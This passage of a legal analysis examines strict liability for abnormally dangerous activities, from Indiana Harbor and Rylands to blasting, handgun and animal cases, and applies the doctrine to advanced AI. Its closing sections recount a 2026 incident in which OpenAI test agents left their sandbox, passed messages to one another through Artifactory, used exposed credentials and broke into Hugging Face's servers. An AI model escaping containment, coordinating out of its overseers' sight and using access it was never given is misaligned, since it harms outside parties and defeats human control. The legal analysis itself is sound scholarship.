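The best-known application of the six factors is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Posner's opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. On January 2, 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, which is used to make plastics, dyes and acrylic fibres, is highly toxic, may cause cancer, and can catch fire at 30°F, just below freezing.

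The Missouri Pacific Railroad took the car to the Blue Island yard, just south of Chicago. There the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a small switching line, was to pass it to another railway for the trip to New Jersey. A few hours after the car arrived on January 9, workers saw liquid gushing from an outlet at the bottom. The outlet's lid was broken. It took two hours to stop the leak, and about 4,000 gallons escaped. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes for a few hours. The state ordered the switching line to decontaminate the site, which cost it $981,022.75.

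The line sued Cyanamid for negligence in maintaining the car, and for strict liability on the ground that shipping acrylonitrile through a large urban area was abnormally dangerous. The trial court ruled for the line on strict liability. Sykes reports that the court gave most weight to the yard's location next to people's homes. It also held that the shipments, though almost daily, were not in common usage, because common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity rather than how often it happens.

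Posner reversed the decision mainly because careful people could have prevented the leak. Acrylonitrile does not corrode the valves of a properly maintained tank car, so somebody had probably failed to maintain or inspect this one. It might have been Cyanamid, the Missouri Pacific, the switching line or the company that owned the car. He reasoned that if care makes spills very unlikely, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to prevent them. He used the same point to answer the chemical industry's warning that strict liability would be devastating. If careful companies rarely have spills, strict liability would add little to their insurance bills.

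He also doubted that anyone could move the activity somewhere safer. Railway lines meet in big cities, and a detour around Chicago could mean a longer trip on worse track, which would make an accident more likely. He suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place rather than the trains, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport.

Posner was also troubled by how far the ruling could reach. Acrylonitrile ranked only fifty-third for hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes. The switching line's lawyer conceded that her argument would make shippers strictly liable for the 52 materials ranked above it and quite possibly for the 72 below. Posner gave no weight to Cyanamid being a huge company and the switching line a small one, because he thought courts should choose the rule that best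 controls accidents, regardless of the parties' wealth.

### Risks that care cannot remove

Posner treats the six factors as parts of a single question, whether negligence can deal adequately with the risk. He would start with factor (c). If reasonable care prevents the accidents, strict liability is unnecessary. If it does not, the defendant may still be able to reduce the harm by moving the activity, doing less of it or giving it up. These changes affect the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does rather than how carefully they do it. Strict liability gives the defendant a reason to consider these changes, because it has to pay for every accident.

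His model case is *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the plants while rushing to help him. The balloonist had to pay the gardener even though he had not been careless, since nobody could steer a balloon accurately at the time. He could, however, have flown somewhere less crowded.

Sykes agrees with the result in *Indiana Harbor* but thinks this reasoning is incomplete. Someone must bear a serious risk that remains after everyone has been careful, and the liability rule determines who has a reason to reduce it. If the injurer pays for everything, the victims have less reason to move away or protect themselves. No one would move a vegetable garden to avoid stray balloons, so strict liability works well in *Guille*. But people can choose not to live beside a railway yard, so the residual risk alone does not show which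 rule would prevent more harm there. In the AI example, the hospital could have protected its network better, but its patient had no way to do so.

The later history of the case also weakens Posner's claim that negligence was adequate. When the case returned to the trial court, the switching line asked for judgment on its negligence claim without a trial. The court refused after Cyanamid offered evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Even if someone had been careless, the line still had to show who, and several companies had handled the car. Victims of an AI system could face the same difficulty if one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it.

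Another objection is based on fairness. Simons notes that the third Restatement's drafters criticised Posner for leaving out ethical arguments for strict liability. If a company exposes outsiders to a serious risk for its own benefit, it may be fair to make it compensate them even when this would not change anyone's behaviour. Bogus is the harshest critic. His *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that the opinion has led courts to avoid calling activities abnormally dangerous, even when businesses impose high risks on others. His complaint partly reflects the influence of the opinion, which most American torts casebooks include.

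### Activities, not substances

Posner's other main idea, that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities", creates a problem for capability-based liability. He was replying to the switching line, which had stressed how toxic and flammable acrylonitrile is. The activity that had to be abnormally dangerous was transporting acrylonitrile through populated areas, which the railways did. Cyanamid made and shipped the chemical. It had also leased, loaded and apparently undertaken to maintain the car, but the switching line had not relied on that to distinguish it from an ordinary manufacturer. Posner added that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable.

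A capability is a property of a model, much as toxicity is a property of a chemical. Under Posner's approach, the hospital patient's family would have to identify something the developer did, such as training the model, releasing it or running it for customers, and show that this activity remained highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Proving that the model could break into networks would not be enough. The point about manufacturers would be especially damaging in a suit over open weights, because the developer gives up control of each downloaded copy, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own servers has more control. Posner drew a similar distinction in explaining why courts had imposed strict liability on companies that stored dangerous chemicals but not on those that merely shipped them.

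Properties still matter as evidence of whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Posner asked whether acrylonitrile was corrosive because a chemical that ate through sound valves would be dangerous to transport no matter how careful the railway was. Similarly, a capability that no safeguard could contain would help to show that releasing the model was abnormally dangerous. A legislature could go further and attach liability to the capability itself, because a statute can override the common law that Posner was interpreting.

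The law on animals is a closer precedent. Under the third Restatement, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable because the animal belongs to a category likely to injure people unless restrained. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category.

In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), an 82-year-old man in Washington state who had been seriously injured by a ram asked the court to make owners strictly liable for all rams, since everyone knows they can be dangerous. The court refused, partly because aggression is normal in rams and goes with the virility that makes them useful for breeding. An AI company could make a similar argument about a model whose skill at finding security flaws makes it both dangerous and valuable to customers.

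### England, Australia and Louisiana

English courts never developed *Rylands* into a general rule for dangerous activities. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured a government inspector inside. She did not allege negligence, and the House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory's land. Lord Macmillan also thought it impracticable to impose strict liability for dangerous things but not safe ones, since danger is a matter of degree. Anyone drawing up a list of dangerous AI capabilities would have to answer that objection.

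The House of Lords reviewed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* again in *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A pipe supplying water to a block of council flats had failed, and the leak went unnoticed for a long time, but neither was due to negligence, according to Litigation Letter's *Rylands v Fletcher lives on*. The water caused an embankment to collapse, leaving a gas main unsupported. The gas company, Transco, repaired the damage and sued the council for the cost. It lost because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. Lord Bingham preferred to speak of "ordinary" rather than natural use, according to e-lawresources' *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council*.

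Like Fletcher, Transco sought to recover without proving negligence, but its claim concerned a much more familiar source of water. The Lords kept the *Rylands* rule but limited it to exceptionally high risks and did not extend it to personal injury. Lord Bingham thought Parliament, rather than the courts, should decide whether to create a broader strict liability for dangerous activities. Even before *Transco*, very few claims had succeeded on *Rylands* alone in a hundred years, according to Estates Gazette. The patient's family could not use the rule in England because their claim concerns a death rather than damage to a neighbour's land.

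The High Court of Australia absorbed the rule in *Rylands* into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v. General Jones* (1994). A contractor's welding had set fire to insulation in a building, and the fire destroyed a company's frozen vegetables. The court still held the building's owner liable. Someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto premises they control has a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, and cannot pass that duty to a contractor. The greater the danger, the more care the law requires, and in extreme cases the required care may come close to a guarantee of safety.

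Fletcher would probably have won under the Australian rule, because the reservoir's builders were careless and the mill owners would have been liable for that carelessness. The rule would help the hospital patient's family less. They could argue that such a dangerous model required exceptional care, but they would still have to identify something the developer or its contractors should have done differently.

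Louisiana kept strict liability for ultrahazardous activities but limited it to two activities. Its Supreme Court had applied strict liability to a chemical company after a gas escape in *Langlois v. Allied Chemical* (1971). In 1996 the legislature amended article 667 of the state's Civil Code, which governs the harm that landowners do to their neighbours, to limit ultrahazardous activity to pile driving and blasting with explosives. Under that article, a court cannot add AI development by analogy, however dangerous it finds the models.

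## Which activities courts have accepted and refused

Blasting, one of the two activities that Louisiana kept on its list, counts as ultrahazardous in nearly every American state, though New York did not treat it that way until 1969 and Maine did not until 2009. Rulings on other activities vary more. Courts have accepted rocket tests and crop spraying as ultrahazardous, mostly refused to include gas mains and handguns, and split over fireworks.

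### Blasting, rockets and fireworks

On November 27, 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. She and a customer whose car was inside sued, and neither tried to prove at trial that the contractors had been careless. They should have lost under an 1893 precedent, by which a careful blaster had to pay for damage from rocks that landed on a neighbour's property but not for damage from the shock alone.

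The New York Court of Appeals overruled that precedent in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969). It reasoned that an explosion in a built-up area is likely to do damage however its force reaches nearby property, and that no amount of care removes the risk. Spano was still not certain to be paid, because the contractors' expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the evidence showed that the blast had caused it.

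A California appeal court extended the idea to rockets in *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), where vibrations from a rocket motor test damaged a neighbour's well. The court thought the company was better placed than the neighbour to absorb the loss and pass it on to the public.

Strict liability does not cover every harm that blasting causes. In *Foster v. Preston Mill*, the mink case described earlier, the trial judge made the blasting company pay only for the mink kits that died after the farmer complained. Washington's Supreme Court reversed that award. Knowing about the mink did not make the company strictly liable, because the noise and vibration that reached the farm were no worse than people there normally put up with.

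The same court decided *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), in which a launching tube tipped over at a Fourth of July fireworks show and a shell flew sideways into the crowd, injuring a spectator. Pyrodyne, which ran the show, argued that following the state's safety rules removed the high risk. The court answered that the rules reduced the risk without eliminating it, and noted that the legislature required at least $1 million of insurance or bonding for each show. Pyrodyne also blamed the shell's manufacturer, but the court held that another party's negligence excuses the defendant only if it was unforeseeable.

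An Illinois appeal court reached the opposite result in *Cadena v. Chicago Fireworks* (1998). It treated the state's regulation of fireworks as a sign that people could handle them safely. The two courts also disagreed about common usage. The Washington judges noted that few people put on public displays and that anyone who does needs a licence, while the Illinois judges relied on how many people watch them and how many towns hold them. Spectators like the Kleins might now have to prove negligence in a state that follows the third Restatement, because they approached the danger to enjoy it.

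### Poisons, petrol and plutonium

In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator released hydrocyanic acid gas, a lethal poison, under a restaurant in Sacramento to kill cockroaches. The gas seeped into the pharmacy next door and overcame an employee who arrived to open it in the morning. California's Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable. Fumigators often used the gas, but few people were fumigators, so the court did not consider the activity common usage.

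Washington's Supreme Court accepted crop spraying as an abnormally dangerous activity in *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977). Pesticide from a neighbouring farm had drifted onto the Langans' organic crops, and they lost their certification and their place in the organic market that year. The court found no evidence that anyone could eliminate drift, which depends on droplet size, turbulence from the aircraft and the weather. It also thought it fair that the people who profited from spraying should pay for the loss.

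*Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) discusses an earlier decision of the same court that is harder to justify. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer carrying petrol broke away from its truck and rolled down a hill onto a highway. A motorist drove into the spilled fuel and died in the explosion and fire. The court gave two reasons for strict liability. The explosion had destroyed the evidence her family would have needed to prove negligence, and even a careful haulier could not guard against hidden defects in the equipment or the road, or against other people's negligence.

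The second reason is too broad, since hidden defects and bad drivers can make almost any heavy lorry dangerous. The loss of evidence is a better ground, and Judge Posner relied on it when he distinguished *Siegler* in the acrylonitrile case. But it would cover many accidents from activities that nobody calls ultrahazardous, and exclude many explosions that leave plenty of evidence.

The best-known nuclear case concerned Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 inspectors found plutonium in her apartment, and tests found it in her body. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued over the contamination. The trial judge told the jury that Kerr-McGee was strictly liable for harm from plutonium from its plant. The company argued that she had taken the plutonium home herself, but the jury rejected this and awarded $505,000 in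 compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

The appeal court accepted strict liability but held that workers' compensation law covered Silkwood's bodily injury, which left only $5,000 for her belongings. It also struck out the punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages, and Kerr-McGee settled two years later for $1.38 million. The case is good authority for treating plutonium as exceptionally dangerous, although strict liability alone won Silkwood's family very little.

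Henson uses atomic energy as her main precedent for AI because its creators, like AI's, admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. The ruling that best supports her is a 2008 federal appeal court decision that producing plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington state was abnormally dangerous. The neighbours who sued blamed their illnesses on radioactive emissions from the site. But plutonium's toxicity was already well established, so the judges did not need to predict whether it was dangerous, and the dispute was mostly about who had to pay.

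### Gas mains, power lines and storage tanks

Courts have mostly applied negligence rather than strict liability to natural gas distribution, even though gas can explode. In *New Meadows v. Washington Water Power* (1984), a telephone cable had allegedly damaged a gas line, and the leak led to a fire. The court, which had also decided *Siegler*, refused to apply strict liability. It accepted that some gas will always leak, but under its reading of the Restatement, the question was whether care could reduce a "high degree of risk" to an ordinary one, not whether care could eliminate it. The court found that testing, corrosion control and the smell that companies add to gas reduced the risk enough.

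This reading makes strict liability much harder to establish. By the same reasoning, the court in *Klein* should probably have rejected strict liability for fireworks, because it agreed that safety rules could reduce their risk.

Courts that refuse strict liability can still ease the victim's burden of proof. In *Mahowald v. Minnesota Gas* (1984), Minnesota's Supreme Court rejected strict liability for a gas explosion but ordered a new trial on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not usually happen without it. The court reasoned that gas does not normally escape from street mains and explode, and that the company knew its own network best. The company therefore had to show either that it had not been negligent or who had been.

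Courts have treated electricity much like gas. In *Kent v. Gulf States Utilities* (1982), a man sued over injuries from overhead power lines in a construction area. Louisiana's Supreme Court refused to call transmitting electricity ultrahazardous because it happens every day and injuries almost always involve a mistake by the utility, the victim or someone else.

Evidence of carelessness can count against a strict liability claim. In *Edwards v. Post Transportation* (1991), a driver pumped sulphuric acid into the wrong tank at a California waste plant and released a toxic gas. The injured man's own expert testified that the acid is safe if people handle it properly. This testimony would have helped prove negligence, but it persuaded the court that strict liability was unnecessary. According to Boston, this in effect requires plaintiffs to prove that they cannot prove negligence.

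The result can also depend on how the judge describes the activity. In *Arlington Forest v. Exxon* (1991), a federal court in Virginia assessed the risk of storing petrol in sound underground tanks, which is fairly safe, rather than in leaking ones. It compared this to driving, which care can make reasonably safe, while "driving too fast" can be made safe only by slowing down. The court reasoned that if plaintiffs could include the carelessness in the description of the activity, they could turn every negligence claim into a strict liability claim.

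New Jersey's Supreme Court described the activity at issue narrowly in *State v. Ventron* (1983). Mercury had escaped from a processing plant into a creek, and the court said there was no safe way to dispose of mercury by dumping it on land or in water. If it had described the activity as processing mercury, it might have found that careful companies could do it safely. A court hearing a suit against an AI developer would face the same choice, and it would reach very different conclusions about safety if it described the activity as "developing a model" rather than "releasing a model that can break into hospitals."

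### Selling a gun and firing one

In most of these cases, the defendant itself carried out the dangerous activity. Gun makers instead sell a product that works as designed, and someone else uses it to commit a crime. Firearms cases therefore test whether a company can be strictly liable for what its product enables other people to do.

In 1982 an inmate breaking out of a jail in Portland, Oregon, shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 pistol designed to fit on the front of a belt buckle, where it looked like a decoration. Burkett argued that designing, making and selling such a gun was abnormally dangerous. The argument was promising in Oregon because its courts had already treated blasting, crop spraying, field burning and natural gas storage as abnormally dangerous.

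In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff. It conceded that a claim about *using* a concealable handgun might arguably fit its earlier decisions, but it treated making and selling one differently because nobody contended that those activities were dangerous apart from what a buyer might later do. Holding the company liable anyway would make it pay for losses just because its business led to them. The court had already refused to treat this theory, called enterprise liability, as a sufficient reason for strict liability.

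A federal appeal court applying Louisiana law had reached the same result a few months earlier. The Fifth Circuit's *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985) combined two suits. In one, a man who had been in a fight outside a bar went in and started shooting, and left a bystander paralysed. In the other, a man kidnapped and murdered a medical student, Kathy Newman. The trial judge in the Newman case had been willing to let the ultrahazardous claim go forward. The Fifth Circuit reversed him because the sale of handguns failed three requirements that it drew from Louisiana's cases:

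- The activity must relate to land or buildings.
- The activity must itself cause the injury, and the defendant must be directly engaged in it. Courts had held blasters and pile drivers liable, but not the companies that made the explosives and the piles.
- The activity must be able to cause injury without substandard conduct by someone else.

The first requirement is the weakest outside Louisiana, because Washington's courts applied strict liability to petrol on a public highway. The second, the distinction between selling and using, doesn't protect manufacturers from liability for what they do at their own sites. In *Green v. Ensign-Bickford* (1991), a Connecticut court held an explosives maker strictly liable for damage from its own experiments with a highly explosive chemical.

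The third requirement would defeat nearly every claim about criminal misuse, including misuse of an AI model. But Alaska's Supreme Court did not follow such a rule in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into a storage site near Anchorage that held 80,000 pounds of explosives and blew it up to hide their theft, damaging property over a wide area. The court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable despite the crime. Those companies still had the explosives on their own site when the thieves set them off, whereas a gun maker has usually lost control of the gun long before a shooting.

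Donna Copier's former husband shot her in 1991 and left her paraplegic. She sued Smith & Wesson, arguing more generally that handgun makers should pay because they make handguns to injure or kill and some buyers are statistically certain to use them that way. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case, *Copier v. Smith & Wesson*, in 1998, so the doctrine did not cover the maker of a working handgun in Utah either.

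The distinction between selling and using does not answer her argument well, because a company that sells a million guns can be surer that some will hurt people than a contractor can be that a single blast will. The practical objection in *Perkins* is more convincing. The judges agreed with another federal court that strict liability would drive gun makers out of business and amount to a "handgun ban by judicial fiat". They did not decide whether any court should make such a change, and held only that a federal court bound by Louisiana law should not.

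Using a gun would not easily qualify for strict liability. In *Miller v. Civil Constructors* (1995), a stray bullet from target practice hit a bystander, and an Illinois appeal court required proof of negligence because careful shooters can virtually eliminate the risk. A gun's capacity to kill in anyone's hands did not make even the shooter strictly liable.

### Maryland's exception for cheap handguns

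Maryland's highest court held gun makers liable without proof of carelessness. Olen Kelley, a grocery store employee, sued the German company Rohm after a robber shot him at the store with a small revolver Rohm had designed. Similar attempts had by then failed in nine states, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc* (1985), the Supreme Court of Maryland began by rejecting the theories that had failed elsewhere. In Maryland, the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities applied only to owners and occupiers of land. The revolver was not defective either, because a gun that fires a bullet where someone points it works as intended. The court also said it could not impose strict liability for handguns in general, because the state's gun laws allowed people to keep and carry them for some purposes.

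The court then created a separate form of strict liability for the makers and sellers of "Saturday Night Specials", small, cheap, badly made handguns. It inferred from federal import restrictions and Maryland's own gun laws that legislators saw little or no legitimate use for these guns. In the court's view, they were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defence, and their main value was to criminals, because they were cheap and easy to hide. The court held that the makers knew this or should have known it. It cited a magazine report in which a salesman recommended one Rohm gun for shops near a ghetto and said he would be afraid to fire another.

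The court could not define the class precisely, so it listed factors, including barrel length, concealability, price, the quality of materials and workmanship, accuracy, reliability and whether the federal government had banned the gun from import. It also considered what the industry, the police, legislators and the public thought of the gun when the company made or sold it. A judge would first decide whether the plaintiff had shown that the gun had enough of these characteristics, and a jury would then normally decide whether it belonged to the class. Small size alone was not enough, because plain-clothes police officers also need small guns.

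A victim who got past that stage had to show that someone had shot them with the gun in a criminal act. The victim's own carelessness was no defence, but anyone who took part in the crime could not sue. Everyone in the chain of sale was liable, including the shop. To be fair to companies that had no warning, the court exempted guns first sold to the public before its ruling, except in Kelley's case.

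*Kelley* is the closest American tort law has come to imposing liability for criminals' use of a named dangerous product, but it did not make liability rise with capability. A well-made revolver is more accurate and reliable than a Saturday Night Special, and so better at killing, yet its maker was exempt. The court treated the cheap guns differently because they had so few good uses. That makes *Kelley* difficult to apply to a general-purpose AI model, whose capabilities are useful to many honest customers.

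In 1988 Maryland's legislature overturned the rule with a law that ended strict liability for injuries from a third party's criminal use of a gun, unless the defendant had conspired in the crime. In exchange, it also set up a board to decide which handguns companies could sell in the state. Voters approved the law in a referendum that November. Maryland therefore still singled out a class of guns, but gave the job to officials who could act before anyone was hurt. Congress went further in 2005 and barred most suits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse.

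The other part of *Kelley*, that a working gun is not defective, remained good law. In June 1999 a three-year-old, Jordan Garris, fatally shot himself while playing with his father's pistol, and his mother sued the manufacturer. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland ruled for the company in *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Company, Inc* (2001), with two judges dissenting, and the state's highest court affirmed in 2002.

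### Wild animals and domestic ones

The law of animals has long imposed strict liability on two grounds. The owner of a wild animal is liable because of its species, while the owner of a domestic animal is liable only if he had notice that the particular animal was abnormally dangerous. In the terms used earlier for AI models, the first rule depends on what a type of animal can do, and the second on the known propensity of an individual animal.

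The English case *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) applied the first rule to a tame, well-trained circus elephant. When a small dog ran barking at it, the elephant went after the dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. Under this rule, a court did not have to examine each animal's character, and an owner could not escape liability by proving that the animal was well trained.

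Under the second rule, a dog that lunges at visitors can give its owner notice of the danger without biting anyone. Often, though, the owner has no notice until the dog has hurt someone, so lawyers sometimes say, inexactly, that the rule gives a dog "one free bite". Many American states have dropped the notice requirement for dogs by statute. California, for example, makes an owner liable for a bite even if the dog has never been vicious before.

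The hardest cases involve a species that is dangerous but useful. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, which Open Casebook reproduces, a man was injured by a ram that its owner had chosen for its friendliness from three bottle-fed orphans. The injured man could not show that the owner knew of any danger, and he had not argued negligence as an alternative, so he lost when the court refused to extend strict liability to all rams.

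In English law, by contrast, the keeper of a domestic animal can be strictly liable under the Animals Act 1971 for dangerous behaviour that is normal for the species, if it is normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances and the keeper knows about it. In *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses broke out of their field and collided with a car on a main road. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two. Horses don't usually bolt, but any horse may do so when it panics, and the keepers knew that. Under this rule, a ram's owner would find it harder to avoid liability by arguing that aggression is normal in rams.

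### What best predicts the result

To find out what decides these cases, Boston read roughly 100 decisions from the previous 35 years, concentrating on those after 1980. He concluded that plaintiffs rarely succeed and that the doctrine was close to extinction, although he had expected to recommend some changes to the Restatement's wording. Twelve years after Nolan and Ursin wrote of the doctrine's "revitalization", he found that it had contracted, even in the states that had used it most.

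When courts refused to apply strict liability, the reason was nearly always factor (c) of the Second Restatement's test, the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care. It is one of six factors, but most courts treated it as indispensable. They also made it hard to satisfy by describing activities broadly, finding the factor unmet even when care could only reduce the risk, and taking safety regulations as evidence that care works.

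No court in Boston's research imposed strict liability after finding that the risk or severity of harm was too low, so those two factors were also necessary. The other three factors, common usage, location and value to the community, seldom mattered. He found the rulings on common usage and location "all over the map", and judges usually discussed an activity's value to the community briefly and without evidence.

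These findings probably make the doctrine look weaker than it is, because Boston's cases, which he calls a sampling, are ones that the parties contested. A contractor who breaks a neighbour's windows in a state with a clear rule on blasting has little reason to contest liability, and many successful claims therefore never produce an opinion. The sample is better evidence that courts were unwilling to add new activities.

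Shavell (2018) gives rarity a larger role in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, where he describes courts as generally requiring that an activity be both dangerous and uncommon. The two accounts can be reconciled. Hardly anyone argues that ordinary driving is ultrahazardous, so the rarity requirement excludes the largest class of dangerous activities without appearing often in disputed cases.

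Boston acknowledges that factor (c) has a weakness as a predictor. Judges usually decide whether care is enough from a general impression of the activity rather than from evidence, so a lawyer may not know the answer until the judge rules. The facts of the cases suggest a more observable sign, which is whether the operator releases something dangerous on purpose. Blasters, fumigators, crop sprayers and fireworks operators do, and they cannot fully control where it goes. Gas companies, power companies and petrol stations try to contain something dangerous, and it usually escapes only when something has gone wrong.

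Courts have imposed strict liability for some failures of containment, but mostly where the quantity was enormous or the substance exceptionally destructive. A Florida court did so in *Cities Service v. State* (1975), after a dam holding back phosphate slime broke. The company was storing billions of gallons behind earth walls, and the slime travelled almost to the mouth of the Peace River, far beyond the mining area. The court agreed that the site was suitable for storing slime, but still held the company strictly liable because the potential damage was so great and even the best care could not ensure that the walls would hold.

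## Applying the ultrahazardous test to advanced AI

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was trying to keep them contained, so the incident resembled a leak from a gas main. Courts have usually made the victims of gas leaks prove negligence. But OpenAI had built a model that was very good at breaking into computers and was having it attack software, which looks more like setting off dynamite. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any work with advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, so lawyers have to argue from the Restatement tests and older cases.

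### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on July 21, it said it had left off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do. A research prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the hacking.

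The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The models could still install software through Artifactory, a tool with limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training runs in May. Copies of the model, called agents, found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and make it send requests to the internet for them.

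An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and that on-call staff decided not to stop the tests. In early July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were online again.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. On July 10, one found login credentials for Hugging Face that were publicly exposed online. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about.

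OpenAI's agents eventually ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, which was more than the benchmark answers reported in July. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. There are no reports of injuries or broken equipment.

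### Training, testing, release and operation

Courts apply the test to an activity, and an AI developer carries on several. It trains a model, uses it internally, releases it, and often runs it on its own servers for customers.

The break-in happened during internal use, where the argument for strict liability is easiest to make. OpenAI ran its own model on its own machines, so it cannot argue, as the gun makers successfully did, that it only sold something other people misused. The break-in is closer to the California rocket test and the case of the Connecticut explosives maker that had to pay for damage from its own experiments.

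Training may be dangerous even before a model has customers, since the agents in the incident first reached the internet during training. Weil would apply strict liability to both training and deployment, and he describes the dangerous activity as creating powerful systems that nobody understands.

Once a developer releases a model, other people decide what to do with it, so the gun cases become a serious obstacle to treating the developer's activity as ultrahazardous, especially for open weights. A company that runs the model for customers does not choose their tasks, but it is better placed than a gun maker to prevent harm because it can monitor what the model does and cut off a customer's access.

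How the judge describes the activity also matters. OpenAI could call it testing software, which is common and safe. Hugging Face might prefer "letting hacking agents run with their safeguards off", but the court in the petrol-tank case refused to let plaintiffs include carelessness in the description. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. "Measuring how well a frontier model can hack" is probably the fairest description, since it includes the danger without assuming carelessness.

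### How large the risk is

A judge has to consider both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so a small chance of a very large disaster can count as a high risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil attributes most of the expected harm from AI to catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

Plaintiffs can quote developers' own statements as evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. Four advocacy groups did so on November 12, 2026, in a suit against five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's securities filing, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.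 Anthropic's disclosures to investors also mention "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A developer that has given investors such warnings will find it awkward to argue in court that the risk is low.

Still, these statements do not measure the risk of any particular activity. Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general, and companies have good reason to list every conceivable danger in a securities filing, because shareholders may sue over a missing warning. A judge deciding whether internal testing is ultrahazardous would want to know how often tests go wrong and how much harm follows.

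The evidence suggests that AI systems often escape containment but cause modest losses. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The chance of some escape is clearly high, but the chance that an escape kills people is much harder to estimate. That second probability matters most under the Third Restatement, which requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm.

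Weil acknowledges that there is no agreement on the size or timing of AI's risks. He argues that liability does not require agreement, because a developer pays only if the harm happens and knows more than any regulator about what its systems can do. A developer that thinks the danger is small should expect to pay little. This is a good reason for a legislature to adopt strict liability, but it does not help a judge, who must find that the risk is high before the ultrahazardous rule applies. High risk was easier to find in the Hanford case, because by then nobody seriously doubted that plutonium was poisonous.

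Henson thinks AI is too unpredictable for a negligence plaintiff to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger, and she argues that this supports strict liability. Her argument works better under the 1977 test, whose six factors do not mention foreseeability, than under the 2010 test, which requires a "foreseeable" risk. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the plaintiff may lose under the 2010 test as well as in negligence.

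The Hugging Face incident was foreseeable in general terms, whether or not anyone could have predicted the flaw in Artifactory. In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gave an example of a possible AI disaster in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar seven months later.

Other AI harms may be harder to anticipate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is very dangerous but does harm within predictable limits. AI's unpredictability could hurt plaintiffs, because strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. For blasting, that includes flying rock but not frightened mink. A court cannot draw that line for "advanced AI" until someone specifies the danger, which is one reason to limit the rule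 to named capabilities.

Under the second Restatement's commentary, the relevant risk is that of the whole enterprise, so a company that runs a model for customers could not show that the risk is small by spreading it over billions of harmless uses. A plutonium plant is not safe just because most working days pass without an accident. The harmless uses are better evidence that the service is valuable and common than that it is safe, and they have no bearing on OpenAI's test, which served no customers.

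### What remains after reasonable care

Weil and his critics mostly disagree about this requirement. Weil expects people to dispute whether frontier AI remains highly risky despite reasonable care, and he accepts that a ruling in favour of strict liability would significantly extend existing law.

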